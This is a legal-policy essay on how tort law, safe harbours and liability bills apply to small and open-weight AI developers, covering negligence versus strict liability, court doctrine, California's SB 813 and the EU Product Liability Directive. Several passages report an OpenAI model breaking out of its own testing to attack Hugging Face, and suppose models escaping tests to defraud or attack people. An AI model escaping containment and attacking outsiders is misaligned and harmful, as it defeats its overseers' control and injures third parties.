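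Suppose a company with $20 million faces a $100 million claim that it is certain to lose in court. It can finish a carefully tested product that will earn $10 million before the trial, or rush out a model with a 5% chance of earning $120 million and a 95% chance of earning nothing. The rushed model would earn less on average, $6 million, but it gives the owners a 5% chance of keeping $40 million after paying the claim, whereas the careful product would leave them with nothing.

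| What the owners can expect to keep | Certain to lose the suit | Even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Careful product | $0 | $15 million |
| Rushed model | $2 million | $14 million |

If the owners have an even chance of winning in court, they do better with the careful product, because they still have a company to protect. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A defendant that may still persuade a jury that it was careful has more to lose, and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. He thinks some incentive to be reckless remains, though, and his greatest fear is that a leading developer in financial trouble will race even faster to build AI far more capable than people.

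A small developer reaches this position after a much smaller accident than a large developer would. If frontier AI laws do not cover it, it need not report that accident, so the authorities may not know about its situation. Its gambles will usually be smaller, because it cannot afford a frontier training run and investors may refuse to fund a company that is about to lose everything. But publishing a dangerous model's weights costs little, and a desperate company might do it to attract customers or a buyer. This reasoning comes from corporate finance theory, and Ramakrishnan gives no example of an AI company behaving this way.

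### Ramakrishnan's change of mind

In September 2024, four months after the joint article that ranked regulation above tort law, Ramakrishnan published a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that direct regulation might be premature, since researchers understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he was calling ex ante regulation "urgently required". He explains the reversal in a footnote, saying that understanding of AI safety is still immature but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". His article cites OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's decision that April to hold back a model because of its hacking ability.

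That reason applies to a small developer as soon as its models acquire the same abilities, which may happen soon. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open-source Chinese models would match the company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. Yet he calls for regulation of frontier developers. If legislatures keep the present thresholds, regulation will cover only the largest companies, and negligence law will remain the main safeguard against harm from other developers.

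### Four repairs to liability

Ramakrishnan lists four changes that legislatures could make to counteract the harm that liability does:

- A developer that loses a suit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
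- After a catastrophe, the officers and directors of a company that had not employed such outsiders would be personally liable to compensate the victims.
- A company would pay penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors could be personally liable, if a catastrophe followed its failure to use a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used. The omission would have to be a plausible cause of the harm.

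None of these needs a compute or revenue threshold, so a legislature could apply them to developers of any size. They still depend on a plaintiff finding the developer and winning. Suppose a company knows its model has caused $10 million of harm, and that victims have a 1 in 10 chance of discovering this if the company keeps quiet. If disclosing the harm meant it would certainly have to pay for it, silence would be cheaper unless the total award after discovery were at least $100 million, which a company with $20 million could not pay.

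Personal liability looks more promising against a small firm. Limited liability normally protects founders' personal assets if the company goes bankrupt. Without that protection, they could lose their houses and savings, which they may care a good deal about even though these would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. The threat would be weaker for a founder whose only wealth is shares in the company.

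The other conditions are harder to apply to small firms. Many leading evaluation groups depend on the large laboratories for access to models, and former employees of those laboratories founded many of them, so even a company willing to pay may have difficulty finding an evaluator that is "credibly independent". The rule on omitted precautions depends on what "comparable" means. If courts compare a ten-person firm only with other ten-person firms, and none of them tests for biological weapons, then skipping those tests would not count as an omission. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any such package could adequately counteract the incentives that liability creates, so he wants independent inspectors with legal powers before harm occurs.

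### The reply from advocates of strict liability

In his August 2024 response to the joint article, Weil rejected the role of stopgap. The best answer to Ramakrishnan on testing is that a company that must pay whether or not it was careless cannot avoid paying by staying ignorant of a danger, and it saves the full cost of any accident that testing leads it to prevent.

The answer works where victims can easily identify the model that injured them. Once OpenAI had admitted that its models carried out the attack, it could hardly have avoided a strict liability claim from Hugging Face by declining to study them. The answer works less well for a publisher of weights, whose best defence is that nobody can prove which model the attacker used. A test showing what the model can do may supply the missing evidence, so Ramakrishnan's warning about strict liability seems right in that case.

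The two sides disagree less about models that behave outrageously. Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability where, for example, a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, since such behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness. They disagree most about criminal misuse of generally useful capabilities, which is a central danger of publishing weights.

For harms too large to pay for, supporters of strict liability would rely on punitive damages after a near miss, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also proposes. That could deter a company before its first accident. But if the award were $2.01 billion, as in Weil's clinical trial example, taking the risk would make sense for almost any small developer. His insurance requirement would help only if the policy covered punitive damages as well as compensation.

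## The case for limiting developers' liability

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how to hold developers liable, but both want the threat of a lawsuit to influence how developers behave. Others think the threat is already too great. Some would cap what developers pay, some would protect those who meet a safety standard, and some want Congress to override state law. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, makes the fullest case for limiting liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, but he wrote the paper in his own name.

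### Suing the maker of a general-purpose tool

Ball is mainly concerned with harm that customers cause others by misusing a model. He accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people, so his proposal would not have protected OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

Ball expects advanced AI to become a foundation for other activity, like the phone network or the electricity grid. American law largely protects the providers of such services from suits over their customers' misconduct, because no company could pay for all the harm people do with electricity. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the phone company. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts that this limits liability much when the product is intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives the drinker a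 human mind, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything the drinkers do afterwards.

The seller of the water would also get only a tiny part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about medical advice and concludes that juries should count benefits to outsiders. Ball would rather keep most misuse cases away from juries. Few cases reach trial, and those few would set the first rules on how to test and safeguard a model. Judges and jurors with no particular expertise would write the rules, and what they covered would depend on which accidents happened to reach court. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

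Tort law varies by state, so developers could also face fifty versions of the rules. A developer that publishes model weights cannot confine different versions to different states, so in practice it would have to satisfy the strictest state. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this variation among states a protection against lobbying.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Defendants have to pay their lawyers even when they win, and much of that cost does not depend on their size. If defending a case through trial costs $2 million, the hypothetical company with $20 million in assets would spend a tenth of them, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. A small developer that took every reasonable precaution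 could therefore win in court and still suffer serious financial damage.

However, Ball also argues that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. By the same reasoning, small developers should attract fewer lawsuits than their richer suppliers, so fixed legal costs matter most when plaintiffs have no rich company to sue.

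Ball's argument about open-weight models applies more directly to uncovered developers. A company that keeps its weights private can always use stronger safeguards than one that publishes them. Ball concludes that any liability rule would probably become strict liability in practice for developers that publish their weights, because a plaintiff could always argue that keeping them private would have been safer. This seems too strong, since negligence law also weighs the benefits of publication. But plaintiffs would certainly make that argument, and a developer could not be sure that a jury would reject it.

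Some opponents of strict liability would limit developers' liability much less. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms, since an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He also sees no theory of tort law that would justify a special rule for AI alone. He expects negligence and products liability to adapt well to AI, as they have to earlier technologies, and he favours specific legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe. On his view, a developer not covered by frontier AI laws would still owe the ordinary duty of care that Ball would suspend for certified companies.

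### What suppliers of implant materials did

The best evidence that liability can drive away the makers of general-purpose inputs comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American producer of jaw implants, went bankrupt after surgeons found that its implants were breaking apart and damaging bone. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states against the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, when it had earned a few thousand dollars from the material.

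Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of suits. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected implant patenting. They used all US medical-device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They classed a technical category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and used other medical devices as the control group. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could have reduced patenting directly. Before 1990, the trends in the two groups did not differ in a way that could explain the result.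 After 1990, patenting in the implant categories fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap widened over time.

A general loss of confidence in implants could have produced the same pattern, so Galasso and Luo also compared American firms with foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. American firms' implant patenting fell relative to foreign firms'. The suppliers lost far less than the smaller industry that depended on them. Implants were a negligible part of their business, so their own polymer patenting did not fall measurably, even at DuPont.

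In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this before-and-after comparison only as an illustration. They estimate that the missing devices cost the public at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out the benefit of any injuries the lawsuits prevented, so it cannot show whether the public was worse off overall.

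Other research suggests that liability does not usually have this effect. Galasso and Luo knew of only two earlier large studies of liability and innovation, one of them their own. Both found that, on average, greater liability was associated with more innovation, perhaps because liability rewards safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later study of medical-device lawsuits, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that firms introduced fewer new products in the categories plaintiffs had targeted, but not in other categories, and that the firms' patenting did not slow.

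### Would publishers of model weights withdraw too?

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. They expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of the firms using their product are small enough to go bankrupt if sued. A large company that publishes model weights fits this description. It may earn nothing from a startup that fine-tunes the model, yet if the startup's version injures people and the startup cannot pay, the publisher is the obvious company to sue, as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt.

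A publisher of model weights is in one respect worse off than DuPont, because it cannot choose its users. DuPont could refuse to sell to implant makers and still supply car and textile manufacturers. A publisher that fears one use may have to stop publishing altogether, which would deny the model to everyone else.

The effect may also be smaller for AI. Implant makers often had no other supplier, but weights that a company has already published remain available, and foreign developers would continue to publish new ones. Some withdrawals would also be desirable. A model that can guide someone through an attack on a power grid is itself dangerous, and a company that withholds it because of liability is responding as Weil intends. DuPont, by contrast, won every trial, so the loss of its polymer deprived patients of a useful material without removing any danger that a court had found in it.

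The study also provides little evidence of how a small laboratory would respond to being sued itself. DuPont withdrew because it had a large business to protect. A rich company whose model falls just below the compute threshold would also have one, but the company with $20 million has much less to lose. Lawsuits could still affect it through its supplier, because a firm that only fine-tunes other companies' models cannot continue for long if the best ones are no longer available.

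### Contracts and certificates instead of lawsuits

Software companies already disclaim most liability in the terms their customers accept. In his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests building on this with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each use. An AI company might offer generous compensation to a florist and much less to a hospital, where mistakes do more damage, and in return it would be immune from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms. Ball concedes that such contracts would not suit catastrophic risks, such as a drug company accidentally causing a pandemic while using AI in its research.

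A 2025 paper proposes a safe harbour for the gravest harms, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, follow its standards and undergo its annual audits. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards or was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own internal use of a model.

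Ball recognises that developers might choose the most lenient body. If the commission found a body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer that relied on that body would lose protection at once. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

He also suggests two weaker versions. Certified developers could receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume they had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Alternatively, the full protection could stop at a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. That second version would work badly for the company with $20 million, because it would be liable only for accidents too large for it to pay for.

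Liability protection in return for certification attracts only companies with a lot to lose. Suppose certification costs $500,000 a year, and two companies each face a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion judgment over a user's misuse. The one with $20 billion would have to pay in full, so the protection saves it an expected $10 million a year, and it joins. The one with $20 million can lose only that much, so the protection saves it an expected $200,000 a year, plus any legal costs it avoids. Unless those legal costs exceed $300,000 a year, it will not join. It would then have no auditor, and the threat of a lawsuit would be as weak as before.

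### What California's SB 813 kept

California considered a version of this bargain but removed the protection. As of March 2025, SB 813 would have given "civil immunity" for harm from models that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators then dropped the presumption too, as the bill's successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

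The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill in January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", fairly, since it offered developers no safe harbour from liability.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. By the start of 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which will assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Negligence law already treats compliance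 with regulations in a similar way.

A developer outside the frontier AI laws could use such an audit in its defence, because the law allowing this defence has no compute or revenue threshold. But it defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's frontier AI law does not require small laboratories to have controls against catastrophe, so it is unclear how much an audit of one would examine.

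### Replies to the case for limits

Ball's comparison with phone companies counts against immunity for developers that frontier AI laws don't cover. He notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. With immunity, a frontier developer might still answer to a regulator or an auditor, but an uncovered developer would have little to restrain it besides criminal law and general consumer-protection statutes.

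Contracts have a similar gap because bystanders don't sign them. In the comments on Ball's essay, a reader named Cullen raised this point and asked why an innocent victim should bear a loss that a careless developer could have prevented. Ball replied that contracts can include compensation for some outsiders, and that he suspects the remaining cases are relatively rare. Cullen also objected to automatically shielding companies that follow industry standards from liability, because the companies setting those standards have a financial interest in making them easy to meet.

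Critics made the same complaint about an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety plan. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost total protection in return for very little. Ball's safe harbour would at least require annual audits, and developers would lose its protection if they were grossly negligent.

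Ball's best reply is that liability does little to prevent catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, and Cullen is also somewhat sceptical that negligence law can manage them. But a small company has the most reason to fear lawsuits over ordinary accidents that cost a few million dollars, which it could pay. A broad shield would also remove its incentive to prevent those accidents, along with any chance of a suit after a near miss.

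The high cost of litigation is usually a bigger problem for an injured person than for the company. Cullen proposes making lawsuits cheaper, perhaps with AI lawyers, instead of abolishing the right to sue. The 1998 implant law offers a precedent for a narrower exemption, since it protected the suppliers of raw materials but left the implant makers liable. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a company that publishes a general model but not a firm that fine-tunes it for a dangerous purpose. That would keep base models available, but victims could sue only the fine-tuner, which may be bankrupt, as Vitek was.

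## Whether courts would hold small and open-weight developers responsible

A victim who can sue only the fine-tuner still has to win the case. Suppose the company with $20 million in assets fine-tunes an existing model to make it better at finding and exploiting software flaws, then publishes the weights for free. An attacker downloads them, shuts down part of the power grid and causes $200 billion of damage. Injuries, deaths and ruined property make up $10 billion of this, and the other $190 billion is business that firms lost during the blackout. Suppose also that the victims can prove which model the attacker used.

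Courts have decided very little about general-purpose models. Lawyers on both sides would argue from older cases about guns, blackouts and dangerous chemicals, and from a few recent rulings about chatbots.

### Duty, and the criminal in between

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises state tort law in treatises called Restatements, which judges often follow. Under the Third Restatement, courts can exempt a whole category of cases from the general duty of reasonable care if they have a good policy reason. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) notes that many AI services are free to the public and may injure distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at release. He thinks some courts might hold that the developer owes those victims no duty of care. Open-weight models, which anyone can download,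 fit Choi's description well.

The company can also point to the attacker's crime in its defence. People generally have no duty to stop others from causing harm, with exceptions such as when they have actively increased the danger. Judges also protect everyday commerce from lawsuits over what customers do. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of car dealers, who do not have to check that a buyer has a driving licence, although some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

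The company would rely most on *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers' careless distribution had let many guns reach the criminal market. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty. It cited the large number of possible plaintiffs and the long chain between manufacturer and shooter, which ran through a distributor, a dealer and often a later buyer or a thief. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse of their products.

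That chain is much shorter in the example, because the company offered the weights directly to the attacker along with everyone else. The company could also have released the model more safely, as some developers do, by giving the weights only to vetted researchers and letting the public use the model through a service it can monitor. Congress has not given AI developers the immunity it gave gun makers.

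The victims would cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the widow of a man killed by an anthrax letter in 2001 alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. An older Restatement rule also supports the victims on causation. If the likelihood of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime does not release that person from liability.

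Much would therefore depend on what the company published. A general writing assistant that a criminal uses to draft better phishing emails resembles the car. A model that its developer has deliberately made better at breaking into computers is closer to the anthrax. I expect most judges would let a jury hear that case, at least for the deaths and injuries.

A developer's liability also depends on what the attacker did to the model. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger, so a developer cannot count on escaping liability just because a user wrote a malicious prompt. A developer has a better defence if someone else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. That defence is strong if the attacker added the hacking ability, but weak if the attacker only removed the model's refusals.

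Some people in the industry would go further and exempt the makers of general models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should apply only to specific applications built for particular customers. Ramakrishnan finds this indefensible as a reading of the law and as policy, though he thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. Even under Ng's view, a company that fine-tunes a model for hacking might count as the maker of an application.

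### Losses too large to allow

Judges also refuse to find a duty when they see no limit to the claims that would follow. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant fell on his building's dark basement stairs during the 1977 New York City blackout. He sued Consolidated Edison, the power company, which had been grossly negligent in the blackout. He had a contract with the company for his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for the stairs. New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty on the stairs, because a wider rule would have exposed it to claims from a city of millions.

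The victims of the attack have no contract with the company that published the weights, so a court that applied the same limit would exclude all of them. They could reply that Consolidated Edison failed to provide a service, whereas this company supplied the means of an attack. The concern still influences courts in California, where many AI companies are based. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an employer had no duty to prevent workers from infecting their families with COVID-19, largely because of the burden such claims would place on the community.

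Claims for the $190 billion of lost business would probably fail. According to Choi, courts often dismiss suits over purely financial loss because such losses are hard to measure and could lead to unlimited liability. A minority of courts allow these suits if the group of victims is clearly limited, but the customers of a power grid are not such a group.

Cutting the damages by 95%, to $10 billion, would make no difference to a company with $20 million, because it would still owe 500 times what it owns. But a rich company whose model falls just below the compute threshold would owe 95% less.

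### Licences and the exemptions in frontier AI laws

Developers that publish weights usually attach a licence that disclaims responsibility and often forbids harmful uses. The licence binds whoever downloads the model, but a hospital patient whose ventilator lost power in a cyberattack never agreed to it, so it gives the developer no defence against the patient. It might entitle the developer to recover its losses from the attacker, if the attacker could be found and had money. It could also help the victims, because a clause that forbids cyberattacks is evidence that the developer foresaw them.

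Choi writes that, in judging whether a developer took reasonable care, the law would expect everyone from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts to know what a reasonably prudent developer would know, just as it holds newly licensed teenagers to the same standard as professional drivers. A small firm could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a commonly used test, or by pointing to the practices of other small firms if all of them were careless. But it would not have to apply cutting-edge research, and the jury could take market conditions into account.

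Choi suggests that the standard for doctors may suit AI better while practices are still changing. A doctor who follows an established minority school of medicine is not negligent, even if most doctors disagree with it. Under that standard, a small laboratory would have more freedom in how it tests a model, but it would still have to follow some recognised practice.

The victims might also try to show the jury what frontier AI laws require of larger companies. The company has broken none of these laws, so the victims could use them only as evidence of what careful developers do. Ramakrishnan quotes a finding in California's SB 53 that safety depends partly on frontier developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The victims would argue that this describes ordinary prudence, and that a small company's hacking model can create as large a risk as a big company's.

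The company would reply that the finding concerns frontier developers, and that the same legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A judge might accept this and not let the jury consider the statute. However, the act exempts small companies from publishing frameworks and filing reports, and it preserves other law, so the exemption hardly shows that the legislature meant to let a small company publish a hacking model without testing it. Even without the statute, the victims could cite the precautions that large laboratories customarily take.

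### Whether a model is a product

The victims could avoid much of this argument by suing for products liability. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, they would only have to show that the design was a substantial factor in their injury. The company would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But these rules apply only to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods. The definition can also include things such as electricity that are distributed in a similar way.

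Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and treated some features as products. A California state judge held the same year that the platforms were not products, though she let the negligence claims continue. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Megan Garcia brought over her son's death, produced the first major ruling on an AI chatbot. The start-up's app let users talk to invented characters. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She found that the defendants could owe a duty of care because releasing the app created a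 foreseeable risk. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Judge Conway also let claims continue against Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. That gave the plaintiff a defendant that could certainly pay damages. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case along with four related ones. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

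### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many of the cases that may settle these questions. Families who blame ChatGPT for suicides and other deaths have sued the company in San Francisco. As of December 1, 2026, they were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold it responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy.

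In a new lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and that she died soon after finishing it. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rulebook forbids the model to reproduce copyrighted text but treats its medical guidance as less binding. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer safeguard. OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court. Plaintiffs suing a small developer that has never written such a rulebook would have less evidence of this kind to cite.

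Other suits concern crimes against strangers, and so are closer to the power grid example. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the killer's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say two employees had recommended telling them. OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits over the shooting, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, that conversations with a chatbot are protected speech, and that it does not have the duty to protect third parties that California imposes on psychotherapists. The judge had scheduled a hearing for December 17 on OpenAI's request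 to move the cases to British Columbia.

OpenAI has made similar arguments about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims' families amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

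A ruling in these cases that a chatbot is a product, or that a developer is not liable for supplying facts to a criminal, could apply directly to publishers of weights. A ruling that OpenAI should have warned the police probably would not, because OpenAI had the killer's messages, whereas a publisher of weights never sees what its users write. A legal duty to warn would give developers one more reason to publish weights instead of running a service they have to monitor.

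### Free releases, internal use and stolen weights

Even if every court agreed that models are products, product liability rules would not cover the cases that Ramakrishnan lists, such as stolen weights, internal use and releases with no commercial motive. But the rules can still cover a company that gives something away to promote another business. If the company in the example published its weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service, the victims could argue that the release was commercial.

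The rules do not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it began inside OpenAI's own tests. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem all the main laboratories share.

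To win a products liability claim, the victims would also need to show that the model was defective. A model that writes working attack code on request may be doing what its designer intended. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that lets an obviously unfit person use a very useful model that nobody can make safe against misuse. The developer is careless in giving that person access, but the design is not at fault. Courts seldom call a product defective just because it is dangerous, unless it has very little social value. Hacking tools do have social value, since software companies use them to find flaws in their own systems, so products liability would probably add little to a negligence claim here.

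### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and judges weigh them together.

| Factor | The company that publishes a hacking model |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people or property | Disputed, since nobody can measure the chance of an attack well |
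| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Favours the victims |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Divided: no safeguard is secure after publication, but the company could have kept the weights private |
| The activity is uncommon | Favours the company, because many people fine-tune published models |
| The activity does not suit its location | Means little for a file on the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, since defenders use the same ability |

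The Third Restatement reduces the test for abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A company that publishes weights can argue that the first requirement isn't met when the danger comes from an attacker who took no care. Courts have used this reasoning to reject strict liability for gun sales. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court explained that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in its improper use.

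Judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities because they usually think negligence law is enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car in a yard near Chicago, and the railway that ran the yard sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner held that the manufacturer was not strictly liable, because the leak seemed to result from carelessness that negligence law could deter. He added that the activity, not the substance, must be abnormally dangerous. By the same reasoning, publishing or storing a model is not abnormally dangerous just because the model is dangerous.

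The doctrine fits a company's own experiments better than it fits a model's release. When a model breaks out of a test and attacks someone, the harm does not depend on a criminal misusing the model, and few companies run such tests. But the type of harm also matters. A Tech Policy Press article that argues for applying the doctrine to advanced AI concedes that judges have traditionally considered the risk of injury and property damage, not data theft or financial loss.

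A legislature could avoid these problems by declaring certain abilities abnormally dangerous, but it would then have to say which ones. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model that can carry out a long attack on a power grid on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between them, only different amounts of risk, which negligence law can already take into account.

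### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care, and a contract cannot exclude that liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, so the rules could apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model. The manufacturer still owes full compensation if a third party's act contributed to the harm, and in some cases a court may presume that the product was defective or caused the injury.

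The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who publishes weights and asks for nothing in return. A developer that charges for its software, or collects personal data for purposes such as advertising, would lose the protection. The company in the example might also lose it if the free model served to promote its paid service. Its licence could disqualify it too, because the directive describes open-source software as something people can freely use and modify, and a licence that forbids certain uses arguably does not fit that description.

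If a manufacturer builds a hobbyist's free model into a commercial product, victims can sue the manufacturer but not the hobbyist. Congress made a similar rule for implant materials.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. In the power grid example, the patient with the ventilator could claim, but the firms that lost $190 billion of business could not.

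Everyone else in Europe has to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in those cases, but said in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### What remains undecided

It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software in Europe. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, including source code on its own, and weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until another program runs them. In American courts, a publisher of weights could argue that publishing them is a form of expression protected as free speech. Choi also reports substantial doubts about whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, applies to text that an AI system generates.

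Congress could resolve whether AI counts as a product under American liability law by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes. Until then, each state's courts will decide the question separately, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* can end a case before an appeals court rules.

In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* to give judges and legislators a common starting point. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads it. The institute's Principles recommend what the law should be in areas with little existing law, whereas its Restatements mostly describe the law as it is. These Principles will not be binding unless a court or legislature adopts them.

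## Which developers the liability bills cover

Legislatures could answer many of these questions by statute, and several have tried. The bills aimed at catastrophes mostly take their scope from the frontier AI laws, so a company that trains with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside both. The bills that cover companies of every size mostly address everyday injuries from chatbots and automated decisions.

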